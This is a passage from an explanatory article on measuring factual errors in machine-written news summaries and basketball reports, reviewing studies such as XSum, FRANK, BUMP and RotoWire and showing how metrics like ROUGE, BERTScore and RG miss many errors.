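| References | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

PTGen, which can copy words from the article, had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones. Copying gives the program the right words but doesn't ensure that it combines them correctly.

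Requiring all three annotators to agree makes these rates conservative. Maynez and colleagues sent 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries to a second round of checking because they contained a marked error, while the table's rates correspond to only about 1,530. Presumably a mark from one annotator was enough for the second round. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73 for individual words. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.)

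In the second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Across the four systems, they found only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations to be true. BERTS2S did best, probably because BERT's earlier training had given it some knowledge of the world.

A summary passed only if all three annotators found support for everything in it. A fifth system, which the researchers left out of the annotation because of its low ROUGE scores, correctly added the year 2016 to the Goldsmith story but called him "Zac Goldwin". Such a summary would fail even though the year was right. The share of individual invented details that were true was therefore probably higher than 6%.

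Maynez and colleagues assumed the references were true without checking them. Most of the unsupported content in the references was extrinsic, and even an intrinsic hallucination in a reference can be harmless. For example, an article might mention Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, and the journalist's summary might still call him "President Obama".

Gilhuly and Shahzad found a similar problem in XL-Sum, the larger BBC collection. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check the facts in summaries against the articles. It classified 69% of the facts in the reference summaries as consistent with the article, compared with 85% to 90% of those in summaries by seven programs. The checker was unreliable, but the gap is larger than its usual error.

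### Why a similarity score can reward guessing

The reference for the Goldsmith article includes the year 2016, which does not appear in the article. A summary that adds "2016" therefore gains a matching word over one that keeps to the article. Gehrmann and colleagues describe the same effect in datasets for writing text from tables.

Guessing can pay even when most guesses are wrong. Suppose a summary of $c$ words shares $m$ words with a reference of $r$ words, so that its ROUGE-1 F1 score is $2m/(c+r)$. If the program adds a word that has probability $p$ of matching another word in the reference, the expected score becomes $2(m+p)/(c+r+1)$. This is an improvement whenever

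$$p > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The four systems had average ROUGE-1 scores between 30 and 38 out of 100. At that level, adding a name or year with a one in five chance of matching the reference summary raises the expected score, even though it would be wrong four times out of five.

Training on such references similarly rewards adding details that the article doesn't support. The systems were trained to assign the highest possible probability to the journalists' sentences, most of which contained something the article did not. A system can learn that a summary usually includes a job title or a year, but when the article doesn't give one, it has to guess.

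### How well the metrics followed the annotators

Maynez and colleagues compared several metrics with the human judgments using Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores. They report the absolute value of each correlation.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
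| ROUGE-L | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

The entailment score, which estimates the probability that the summary follows from the article, was clearly the best metric. Its correlation with faithfulness was only moderate, at 0.431. Squaring that gives 0.19, so the score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the faithfulness ranks, compared with 4% for ROUGE-1. The entailment model was trained on pairs of single sentences, not on whole articles paired with summaries, so a better-suited model might have done better.

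The question-answering score, which checks whether the article gives the same answers as the summary, was almost unrelated to the human judgments. One reason is that the program generated its questions from the summaries, including their invented parts, and often found the expected answer in the article anyway.

The low figures for ROUGE and BERTScore are partly due to XSum's references. When a reference contains unsupported details, matching it more closely can make a summary less faithful. Both metrics ranked BERTS2S, the most faithful system, first, but ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore ranked the other three in reverse order of faithfulness. The differences between those three systems' scores were not statistically significant.

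A further experiment used the entailment model to select the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%, while ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. A developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected this improvement. However, a system could always pass an entailment check by copying the article's first sentence, so Maynez and colleagues recommend combining entailment with a metric that compares the summary with a reference.

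### Error rates of current summarizers

The error rates from 2020 are out of date. The four systems were small and learned to summarize from XSum's flawed references, whereas current language models can summarize when instructed, without training on such a dataset.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary functions of three web browsers. In February and March 2026, they collected summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. GPT-5.5 split the summaries into sentences and labelled each sentence as supported by the article, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. Human annotators labelled 880 sentences from 90 summaries, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs on 94%. Two annotators who both labelled 269 of the sentences agreed on 87%, so the human labels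 are also open to some doubt.

| Browser | Supported sentences | Unverifiable | Contradicted | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (Copilot) | 88.3% | 9.9% | 1.8% | 25.3% |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 83.4% | 14.3% | 2.4% | 42.1% |
| Chrome (Gemini) | 76.6% | 20.1% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

On average, 17% of the sentences in a browser summary were not fully supported, compared with 73% to 79% of the single-sentence summaries in the 2020 study. But the browser summaries in the human-checked sample had about ten sentences each, and 58% to 88% of summaries contained at least one unsupported sentence, which is not obviously better than in 2020.

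Neither comparison is entirely fair. A browser can stay close to the article's wording over ten sentences, while XSum requires a single sentence in a journalist's style. The rules for counting an error also differed.

The errors were much milder. Xia and colleagues analyzed them by hand and traced most to imprecise wording or to added background that tended to be true. They estimate that only 5% of the inaccuracies, or less than 1% of all sentences, were made-up claims that the article neither supported nor implied. That estimate is rough because, at the average error rate, 880 sentences would contain about 150 inaccuracies, and 5% of those is fewer than ten.

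Additions still outnumber contradictions, just as extrinsic hallucinations outnumbered intrinsic ones in 2020. The categories do not match exactly, since "former London mayoral candidate" would count as intrinsic in the older scheme but unverifiable in the newer one. The clearest change is that most additions in the browser summaries seem to be true, whereas most in the XSum summaries were false.

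Other recent studies disagree about the share of errors that are extrinsic. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), 95% of the faithfulness errors in summaries of whole books were extrinsic. *HALoGEN* (2025) found only 17 extrinsic errors among 100 hand-coded hallucinated statements from the summaries of more capable models, and 11 of the 17 came from one small model. It excluded statements whose support was ambiguous, which may have removed many extrinsic errors. The share evidently depends on the task, the model and the rules for counting, so these studies do not establish a general shift.

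Additions can be a more serious problem in specialist texts. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator used a scale from 1 to 3 (fully faithful) to rate 51 pairs of clinical-trial summaries by three language models. Unsupported claims were the main fault, with an average rating of 1.55.

Studies disagree on whether people still write more faithful summaries than models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had three people rate each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Human reference summaries scored higher on faithfulness than those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. The gaps on faithfulness and informativeness ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 points. Liu and colleagues argue that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add context deliberately, while models more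 often invent it. But in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries scored only 77 to 85 out of 100 on faithfulness and performed well below the best models overall.

Human annotators also miss errors, especially when they give one verdict for a whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examined summaries that people had labelled faithful in four datasets. Five language-model judges unanimously flagged 2% to 40% of these summaries, depending on the dataset, as containing an unsupported sentence. A human reviewer rechecked 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. Asking annotators to mark individual words, as Maynez and colleagues did, makes such oversights less likely.

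## Which kinds of error metrics notice: the FRANK study

Maynez and colleagues labelled unsupported content only as intrinsic or extrinsic, which does not show whether a metric detects a wrong name better than a wrong verb. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorted the errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries into seven types and tested which types affect the scores of common metrics. Its annotators took the source article as the truth, so the results concern faithfulness, although the paper uses the term factuality.

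### Seven types of error

A sentence usually describes an event or state (the predicate), its participants, and circumstances such as time and place, and any of these can be wrong. Other errors are in how sentences are connected, or in content that nobody can check against the article. The examples below are errors that a summary of the Norrby item could contain. In that item, the waterworks found bacteria in a well on Tuesday, and the city then told 340 households to boil their tap water.

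| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Predicate | "The city forbade 340 households to boil their water." |
| Frame | Entity | "The city told 430 households to boil their water." |
| Frame | Circumstance | "The waterworks found the bacteria on Friday." |
| Discourse | Coreference | "The waterworks found bacteria. They must boil their water." |
| Discourse | Link | "The waterworks found bacteria after the city told people to boil their water." |
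| Unverifiable | Outside the article | "The bacteria came from a farm upstream." |
| Unverifiable | Grammar | "The city households boil told until." |

In the coreference example, "they" has nobody to refer to. Bad grammar counts as an error only if it makes the sentence impossible to understand.

FRANK's scheme has no category for numbers, unlike the one researchers later used for basketball reports. A wrong number in "430 households" is an entity error because the number describes a participant, while a wrong date is a circumstance error. A name that never appears in the article can count as outside content.

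### The annotations and the mix of errors

Half of the 500 articles came from XSum and half from CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with summaries of about three sentences. Pagnoni and colleagues used the output of five systems for CNN/Daily Mail, and for XSum they used the four systems that Maynez and colleagues had studied.

Three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 sentences, decided whether it was correct and, if not, chose the type of error. They agreed moderately on whether a sentence was correct (Fleiss's kappa of 0.58), but their majority verdict matched an expert's well (kappa of 0.86 on 201 sentences). They agreed less about the type of error, with a kappa of only 0.39 on sentences that all three considered wrong, so the results for particular types are less certain than the overall ones.

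Coreference errors were especially easy to overlook. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" refers to and may not notice that the summary never mentions those people.

Annotators found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The XSum figure is higher than the 73% to 79% that Maynez and colleagues found for the same systems, partly because only two of the three annotators had to find an error for it to count.

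The types of error also differed between the two datasets. In CNN/Daily Mail, entity errors were the most common type for most systems, at 25% to 56% of a system's errors, and coreference errors made up 15% to 39%. Content from outside the article made up 34% to 45% of errors in XSum, compared with 4% to 17% in CNN/Daily Mail. XSum had almost no discourse errors because its summaries are one sentence long.

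### Why an ordinary correlation would mislead

The gap between the two datasets can make a useless metric look good. The CNN/Daily Mail summaries are longer than the XSum ones and more often correct, so a metric that only counted words would correlate with faithfulness over the whole collection. Yet it could not distinguish a correct XSum summary from an incorrect one.

Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used *partial correlation*, which removes the effect of a third variable. Here that variable is the group $c$ to which a summary belongs, meaning its combination of dataset and system. Let $m_i$ be the metric's score for summary $i$, and $h_i$ the human score, which averages the judgments of its sentences. Subtracting the group means gives

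$$\Delta m_i = m_i - \bar{m}_{c(i)}, \qquad \Delta h_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{c(i)}$$

The partial correlation is the Pearson correlation between $\Delta m$ and $\Delta h$. It is high only if summaries that score above their group's average on the metric also tend to be more faithful than the group's average.

The correction had a large effect on the result for FEQA, a question-answering metric. FEQA's scores seemed to rise with faithfulness across the whole collection, but they hardly changed with it within the groups, and the partial correlation was 0.00.

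Partial correlation also excludes any real ability a metric has to tell accurate systems from inaccurate ones, so the results below show only how well it separates better from worse summaries produced by the same system.

### Which errors each metric noticed

To find out which errors a metric responded to, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recomputed the correlation. If the correlation fell, the metric had been responding to the omitted errors. The table gives the partial correlations and the test results.

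| Metric | All | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Noticed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 | unverifiable | most frame errors |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 | frame, unverifiable | discourse |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 | all three groups | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 | unverifiable | frame, most discourse errors |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 | frame | discourse |
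| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | a few unverifiable | frame, discourse |

FactCC tests entailment for whole sentences, and DAE tests it for pairs of grammatically linked words. QAGS, like FEQA, uses question answering. In this study, BERTScore compared the summary with the article instead of the reference summary.

None of the correlations is high. Even BERTScore's 0.27 corresponds to only 7% of the variation in the human scores. When the correlations are computed on ranks instead of raw scores, FactCC does best, with 0.30 against 0.24 for BERTScore.

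For the two general-purpose metrics, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, most of the correlation came from unverifiable content. An invented detail usually adds words that match nothing in the other text, and garbled grammar breaks up matching sequences. Frame errors, which include many wrong names and numbers, had little effect on BERTScore, and ROUGE-L's correlation with them was negative. FactCC was the metric most sensitive to frame errors.

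FactCC and DAE did far worse on XSum, perhaps because so many of the errors there involve information from outside the article. DAE was also at a disadvantage on CNN/Daily Mail because it processed only part of the longer articles.

### Injecting errors into correct summaries

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) took 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets. They put up to three errors into each summary and scored the altered summaries against the source. The table shows the average ROUGE-1 score (out of 100) for the two news datasets.

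| Maximum errors per summary | XSum, entity errors | XSum, other errors | CNN/Daily Mail, entity errors | CNN/Daily Mail, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.61 | 10.61 | 14.33 | 14.33 |
| 1 | 10.49 | 10.76 | 14.11 | 14.37 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 10.86 | 13.95 | 14.38 |
| 3 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 13.82 | 14.38 |

Wrong entities lowered the score slightly, but other errors raised it. The same was true of ROUGE-L. The scores probably rose because some alterations add common words that also occur in the article. On the third dataset, which consists of conversations, both scores fell for both kinds of error.

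BERTScore fell slightly in every case. With up to three entity errors per XSum summary, it went from 83.76 to 83.21, while a summary of an unrelated article scored 80.08. Gabriel and colleagues report correlations close to −1 between the number of errors and the score for most metrics, but they computed these from three averages. Such a correlation shows that the average score falls steadily as errors increase, which doesn't mean anyone could use the score to find an error in a single text.

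To build the 889 pairs in *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to change a CNN/Daily Mail reference summary as little as possible so that it contained one new error. For 693 pairs the workers had to produce a particular type of error, and for the rest they could choose the type.

The pairs allow two tests. *Consistency* is the share of pairs in which the altered summary scores lower than the original. *ROC AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen altered summary, which may belong to a different article. Guessing gives 50% on both, ignoring ties. These are the results for the 693 pairs, with every metric using the article for comparison:

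| Metric | Consistency | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| DAE | 87.9% | 63.7% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| BERTScore | 81.4% | 55.0% |
| ROUGE-2 | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| BLEU | 66.1% | 50.6% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.2% |

BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a summary given the article, scored the altered version lower in 92% of pairs. But its scores vary so much between articles that they are of little use for deciding whether a single summary is correct. COMET had the same weakness with wrong numbers in translations. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, best separated correct summaries from incorrect ones.

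Errors that reused material from the article were harder to detect. ROUGE-2 scored the altered summary lower in 57% of these pairs, and in 78% of pairs where the error introduced something new. In one pair, the value of a drug haul changed from $105 million to $250 million. The article mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine, so the wrong number also appears there.

The freely chosen errors could be subtler. One worker changed a building's "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one, and only 4 of 12 metrics gave the altered summary a lower score. When another worker replaced the same elevator shaft with a staircase, 9 of the 12 metrics lowered the score.

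### Tests with changed names and numbers

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, built 24 test sets, called AdvFact, by automatically altering names, numbers and other parts of sentences. They tested six programs that label a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article. One of them, FactCC, was right 86% of the time on a set of sentences written by summarization systems. On altered versions of that set, its accuracy was 87% with replaced entities, 55% with edited numbers and 13% with antonyms. FactCC's training data contained artificially swapped entities and numbers, but no antonyms.

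A checker can score higher on altered text without having found the alterations. On sentences from reference summaries, FactCC's accuracy rose from 41% to 63% when antonyms made all of them wrong. But it rejected nearly the same share of sentences before the change (59%) as after it (63%). FactCC tends to reject heavily reworded sentences whether they are right or wrong.

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damaged human-written texts by increasing amounts. A metric failed a test if its average score did not keep falling as the damage increased. One test swapped names within a summary, such as "Boston" and "Paris", and they list no metric as failing it. Many metrics, including BERTScore and ROUGE-L, failed a test that cut off the end of a summary, because the shorter text's higher precision against the references offset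 its lower recall.

He and colleagues had no such test for numbers. But when they used a search program to find changes to a translation that BERTScore would not penalize, some of the changes it found were to numbers. Replacing "seven coworkers" with "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%. They then tried to turn the patterns into general rules but failed, because the changes misled BERTScore only in some sentences. Their experiments therefore show that BERTScore can miss a wrong number in a particular text, but not that it ignores numbers in general.

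### Why real and injected errors lead to different verdicts

FactCC was among the best metrics in FRANK but had the lowest consistency in BUMP, while FEQA did poorly in FRANK but had high consistency in BUMP. In the XSum test of *GO FIGURE*, injected entity errors reduced FEQA's score from 27.87 to as little as 15.81. On 250 XSum summaries with errors made by summarization models, FEQA's correlation with the level of error was 0.04, whereas a good metric's would be clearly negative. BLEU passed every translation test by He and colleagues, although neural metrics follow human ratings more closely.

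One reason is that the injected errors differ from those that models make. Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared the two by hand in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. In XSum summaries by BART, a language model, 60% of the errors introduced new content. In CNN/Daily Mail summaries, most errors misreported an event, often when a system merged or shortened sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. Simple rules that swap names, numbers and pronouns rarely produce such a mistake.

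Goyal and Durrett then trained checkers on artificial errors, and these checkers scored over 90% on new artificial errors. Their balanced accuracy on real summaries was mostly around 75% for CNN/Daily Mail and between 51% and 54% for XSum, hardly better than chance. Training on 2,000 human-annotated XSum summaries raised the best XSum result to 79%. The same kind of training gave at most 56% on CNN/Daily Mail, so even real errors from one dataset are poor training data for detecting those in another.

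Chen and colleagues found further evidence of this when they retrained FactCC with about 35,000 additional altered examples. On the set described above, its accuracy rose from 9% to 80% on antonyms but stayed at 88% on the systems' original sentences. On three other sets of system-written sentences, it improved by 1 to 4 points. A developer who tested only on the injected errors would have greatly overestimated the improvement on system-written sentences.

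Tests on real errors can also make a metric look better at detecting errors than it is, since its score may respond to clumsy or heavily reworded writing instead of the error. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) reports on a small classifier trained to predict from surface features alone whether a summary was faithful. All six metrics tested did best on the summaries that the classifier confidently got right, and worse on those it got wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that five recent metrics were biased against heavily paraphrased text.

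Injecting errors avoids this problem only if the test controls for other effects of the change. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of summary metrics, appended unrelated sentences to summaries. ROUGE and BLEU fell steadily, as they should, while several metrics meant to assess content did not. But ROUGE and BLEU also fell steadily when the study merely made the prose longer, so their fall in the first test is weak evidence that they detect irrelevant content.

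Injected errors are best for exposing a specific weakness. If changing a number in the text leaves a score the same or raises it, the metric has missed that error, however well it correlates with human ratings. A lower score proves less, because the drop may be too small to be useful, as with COMET. Only real errors can show how often a metric would help with a particular system's output, and those results go out of date as newer systems make subtler errors.

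Ramprasad and Wallace combined the advantages of both methods by using summaries in which people had found real errors and corrected them with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher and give nearly the same score after harmless rewording. Scores from QuestEval, a question-answering metric, did not rise meaningfully after the corrections. On most of the other metrics, adding a random sentence from the source to the end of a faulty summary raised its score, often by as much as correcting the error did. Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted to grade each summary, consistently gave the corrected versions higher scores while its scores changed little after the harmless edits.

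## Wrong names and numbers in basketball reports

*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) examined three systems that write basketball reports from tables of statistics. Each system averaged at least 16 errors per report, though two of the three had scored high on the usual metric for checking the facts. Checking a report against a table looks easier than checking a summary against a news article, because the program can look up each name and number instead of having to interpret two texts.

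### The RotoWire task

The systems wrote their reports for a task called RotoWire. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) built it from about 4,900 professionally written reports on games in the NBA, the main North American basketball league. The reports average 337 words, and each comes with a table of 628 *records* of statistics for the game. A record, such as (Russell Westbrook, POINTS, 50), consists of an entity (a player or team), a type of statistic and a value. The system has to choose the records worth mentioning and describe them in the style of a sportswriter.

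Wiseman and colleagues compared several neural systems with a simple program that filled in the blanks in fixed sentences. The program introduced the two teams, listed the statistics of the six top scorers and added a closing sentence. It had a BLEU score of 6.8, compared with 14.5 for the best neural system. But it copied its statistics from the table, while the neural system wrote that the Rockets managed "to out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49".

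### Ten errors in four sentences

Thomson and colleagues illustrate the types of error with a passage about a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns. The passage combines edited fragments from several systems, so it has more errors than a typical passage of its length. It correctly reports that the Grizzlies won 102–91 in Phoenix, but annotators would mark ten other details:

| In the passage | Category | What was true |
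|---|---|---|
| The Grizzlies' record is 5–2 | Number | They had no losses |
| The game was on Monday | Name | Wednesday |
| It was at the Talking Stick Resort Arena | Name | US Airways Center |
| The Grizzlies had a "strong" first half | Word | They did not play well |
| They "out-scored" the Suns in that half | Word | The Suns scored more |
| They scored 59 points in it | Number | 46 |
| The Suns scored 42 | Number | 52 |
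| Marc Gasol was "leading" them with 18 points | Word | Mike Conley scored 24 |
| Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points | Context | He played for the Suns |
| Thomas is averaging 19 points this season | Not checkable | – |

A program could not find all of these errors by looking up single values. The table gives the points for each quarter, so the program has to add two quarters to check the half-time score. It has to compare Gasol with all his teammates to reject "leading". Thomas did score 15 points, and the sentence is misleading only because it follows one about the Grizzlies.

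### How the relation generation metric works

Wiseman and colleagues found BLEU unsatisfactory for reports of this length because it mainly rewards fluent writing. They argued that extracting facts from a report is much easier than writing an accurate one, so a program that extracts facts could check a program that writes. Their *relation generation* metric (RG) works as follows:

1. In each sentence, the program lists the entities (players, teams and cities) and the possible values (numbers and certain words), and forms every pair of an entity and a value.
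2. A neural classifier predicts how the two are related. It might decide that 95 is the number of points the Miami Heat scored, or that the entity and the value have nothing to do with each other.
3. Each related pair becomes a record, such as (Miami Heat, 95, POINTS).
4. The program looks up every extracted record in the table.

If $E$ is the set of different records extracted from the report and $S$ the set of records in the table, then

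$$\text{RG precision} = \frac{|E \cap S|}{|E|}$$

Two companion metrics compare the extracted records with those from the reference report to check whether the system chose similar facts and put them in a similar order.

Training the classifier required no hand-labelled examples. Wiseman and colleagues took the human-written reports and looked up every pair of entity $e$ and value $m$ in the game's table. If the table had a matching record, its type became the label. If it had none, the label was "no relation". A player may have five rebounds and five assists, in which case a "five" in the text matches two types. The training therefore minimizes

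$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(e,m)} \log \sum_{t \in T(e,m)} p(t \mid e, m)$$

where $T(e,m)$ is the set of types that the table allows for the pair. The classifier loses nothing for choosing one allowed type over another.

On reports it had not seen in training, the classifier was over 90% accurate and found about 60% of the relations that the tables supported. RG precision was 92% for the human-written reports, 72% for the best neural system and 99% for the fill-in program.

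### Why a high RG score can hide many errors

RG can catch a simple copying error. If a report gives Gasol 28 points instead of 18, the wording still shows that the number refers to his points, so the classifier will probably extract (Marc Gasol, 28, POINTS), which is not in the table.

Many false statements never become records. The classifier learned only from facts that were in the tables, and everything else in its training data had the label "no relation". A half-time score matches no type of record, so the classifier tends to skip it. RG precision counts only the extracted records, so a skipped error does not affect it.

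In an extreme example, the fill-in program ended every report with a statement that one team would next host the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls. That must have been false for nearly every game, but the program still scored 99%.

Suppose the classifier extracts 30 records from a report and 27 of them are in the table, so RG precision is 90%. If the report also makes 13 false statements that the classifier misses, it contains 16 errors, but the score reflects only three of them.

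Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, measured how many errors RG finds. They used an extended version that also extracts weekdays and next opponents, and compared its results with 418 errors that people had marked in 21 reports.

| Type of error | Errors marked by people | RG recall | RG precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 34% | 57% |
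| Name | 105 | 39% | 76% |
| All others | 129 | 0% | – |

Precision here means the share of RG's reported errors that people had also marked, so more than 40% of the number errors it reported were false alarms. RG found about a quarter of all the errors. It missed, for example, a claim that a player had scored 37 points over his last two games. The total was 33, but the table covers only one game.

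Researchers nevertheless relied on RG to judge whether their systems were becoming more accurate. *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (Puduppully, Dong and Lapata, 2018) reported an RG improvement of about 12 percentage points over Wiseman and colleagues' system. *A Hierarchical Model for Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel and colleagues, 2019) also used RG. According to Thomson and colleagues, the two later systems both had RG precision above 0.87 but made 19 and 17 errors per report.

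### Three annotators and a majority vote

The error counts come from a protocol that Thomson and Reiter designed as a standard for testing metrics. Annotators mark every wrong word or phrase, assign it to one of six categories and, if they can, supply the correction:

- *Name* covers people, teams, places and days of the week.
- *Number* covers numbers in digits or words.
- *Word* covers any other incorrect word, such as "out-scored".
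- *Context* is for statements that are literally true but misleading where they stand.
- *Not checkable* is for claims that would take too long to check, or that nobody can check, such as what a player was worried about.
- *Other* is a last resort, mainly for nonsense.

Thomson and Reiter tried categories closer to those of linguistics, but some annotators struggled with them.

They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Candidates had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 who attempted it, ten made no real effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed annotated all the reports, each spending roughly 25 minutes per report. At about US$20 an hour plus Amazon's fee, each report cost around US$30 to annotate. It also took about half an hour of a researcher's time.

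The researcher spent that time on curation, which means merging the three sets of marks into one list. An error goes on the list if at least two of the three annotators found it, even if they marked it differently.

Thomson and colleagues checked the final list of errors, which covers 90 reports, by having four people review the 796 errors on which the annotators had not fully agreed. If the undisputed errors are counted as valid, 98% of the listed errors were valid. Three of the four reviewers were the original annotators, so the check was not fully independent. Each annotator alone had found 82% to 87% of the listed errors. One person probably finds a smaller share of all errors, because the list leaves out those that only one of the three annotators noticed.

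### One mistake, two ways to count it

Thomson and Reiter give an example in which Lou Williams scored 14 points and had one rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 and had six. A report states that "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds". An annotator can mark this as one wrong name, because the figures are Hill's, or as two wrong numbers. If the sentence had also given Hill's assists, there would be three wrong numbers but still only one wrong name. Under the protocol, annotators choose the correction that requires the fewest marks.

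That rule is hard to apply to some sentences. One system wrote that "the only other Raptor to reach double figures in points was Dwyane Dragic", followed by a string of statistics. No such player exists. Two annotators assumed the sentence was about Goran Dragić, who played for the other team, and marked seven errors. The third assumed it was about Lou Williams, who did play for the Raptors, and marked nine. The majority version went on the list, but nothing in the sentence shows which player the system was describing.

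The number of errors in a report therefore depends partly on the counting rule, which also matters when researchers test a metric. Where people had marked one wrong name, RG usually reported several wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter counted these cases as matches by hand, so this difference does not explain RG's low recall.

### Errors by the three systems and by sportswriters

Thomson and colleagues applied the protocol to 30 reports from each system and to 40 of the human-written reports in RotoWire. The table shows the average number of errors per report.

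| Writer | Name | Number | Word | Context | Other | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman's system | 6.50 | 10.33 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 24.33 |
| Puduppully's system | 5.67 | 7.50 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 18.80 |
| Rebuffel's system | 5.53 | 4.67 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 16.83 |
| Sportswriters | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

If uncheckable statements are not counted, the sportswriters made 1.58 errors per report and the systems made 10 to 15 times as many. Thomson and Reiter estimate that a published sports story should have less than one error, and preferably no more than 0.1. For medical reports that support clinical decisions, they suggest a limit of 0.001.

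Newer systems improved mainly on numbers. Name errors hardly fell, and most did not involve players. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) analyzed 60 reports in more detail. Of their 317 name errors, 162 were wrong teams, 128 were wrong weekdays, and only 21 were wrong players. Many came from the last sentence, which usually gives each team's next game. The systems had no data about upcoming games, so the details they generated were usually wrong. Sportswriters often end their reports this way, and the systems learned to do the same, much as the XSum systems learned to add details that the article did not contain.

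Some word errors involved terms with an exact definition. A player has a "double-double" with at least ten in exactly two of five statistics, such as points and rebounds. A few lines of code could check this, but the systems misused the term 23 times in the 60 reports.

The number of human errors surprised Thomson and colleagues, who had expected these reports to be of very high quality. One writer swapped two digits and gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34. Others seem to have copied a value from a neighbouring row or column. A few of the errors are matters of opinion, such as whether a team was "desperate" with a quarter of the season still to play.

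The researchers also planted 355 simple errors in these mostly accurate reports to keep the annotators alert. At least two of the three annotators found 94% of these. The figures in the table exclude the planted errors.

### Truth in the world or support in the table

The protocol measures factuality, whereas the annotators of XSum and FRANK mainly judged faithfulness to the article. Thomson and colleagues give three reasons for choosing factuality.

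They mainly argue that a good report includes inferences that are very likely but not certain. For example, a table may show that the Grizzlies played at home without naming the city. A system that writes "in Memphis" will nearly always be right, although the NBA occasionally holds games abroad. A strict test of faithfulness would always count the phrase as an error, which would give developers a reason to remove useful information.

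The second reason is that people who know basketball can use their usual websites to check what happened, without having to find out whether each fact was also in the system's input. The third is that the exact input may be unknown. A system that draws on databases, free text or the internet has no single table to compare the report against.

The disadvantage is that a lucky guess counts as correct. If a system with no schedule data announces that the Suns will play next in Boston, and they do, annotators mark no error. Thomson and Reiter acknowledge this and accept that other researchers disagree. Their choice makes sense for a reader who wants to know what happened, but a developer has more reason to care about the lucky guess, since the same system will guess wrong about another game.

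The choice also affects how to read the "not checkable" column. The three systems' uncheckable statements were almost always false. The sportswriters made about three times as many, but theirs were presumably true much more often, because the writers had first-hand information and knew the teams' history.

### What automatic methods found in the 2021 shared task

In 2021, Thomson and Reiter invited other researchers to find cheaper ways of detecting the same errors. Four teams took part. They received 60 annotated reports for training, and the organizers tested their methods on another 30, which contained 622 errors. The team from Laval University submitted a method in which a program highlights suspicious passages and one person makes the final decisions. The organizers also scored the program's highlights without the human step.

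| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Laval, program and person | 0.84 | 0.88 |
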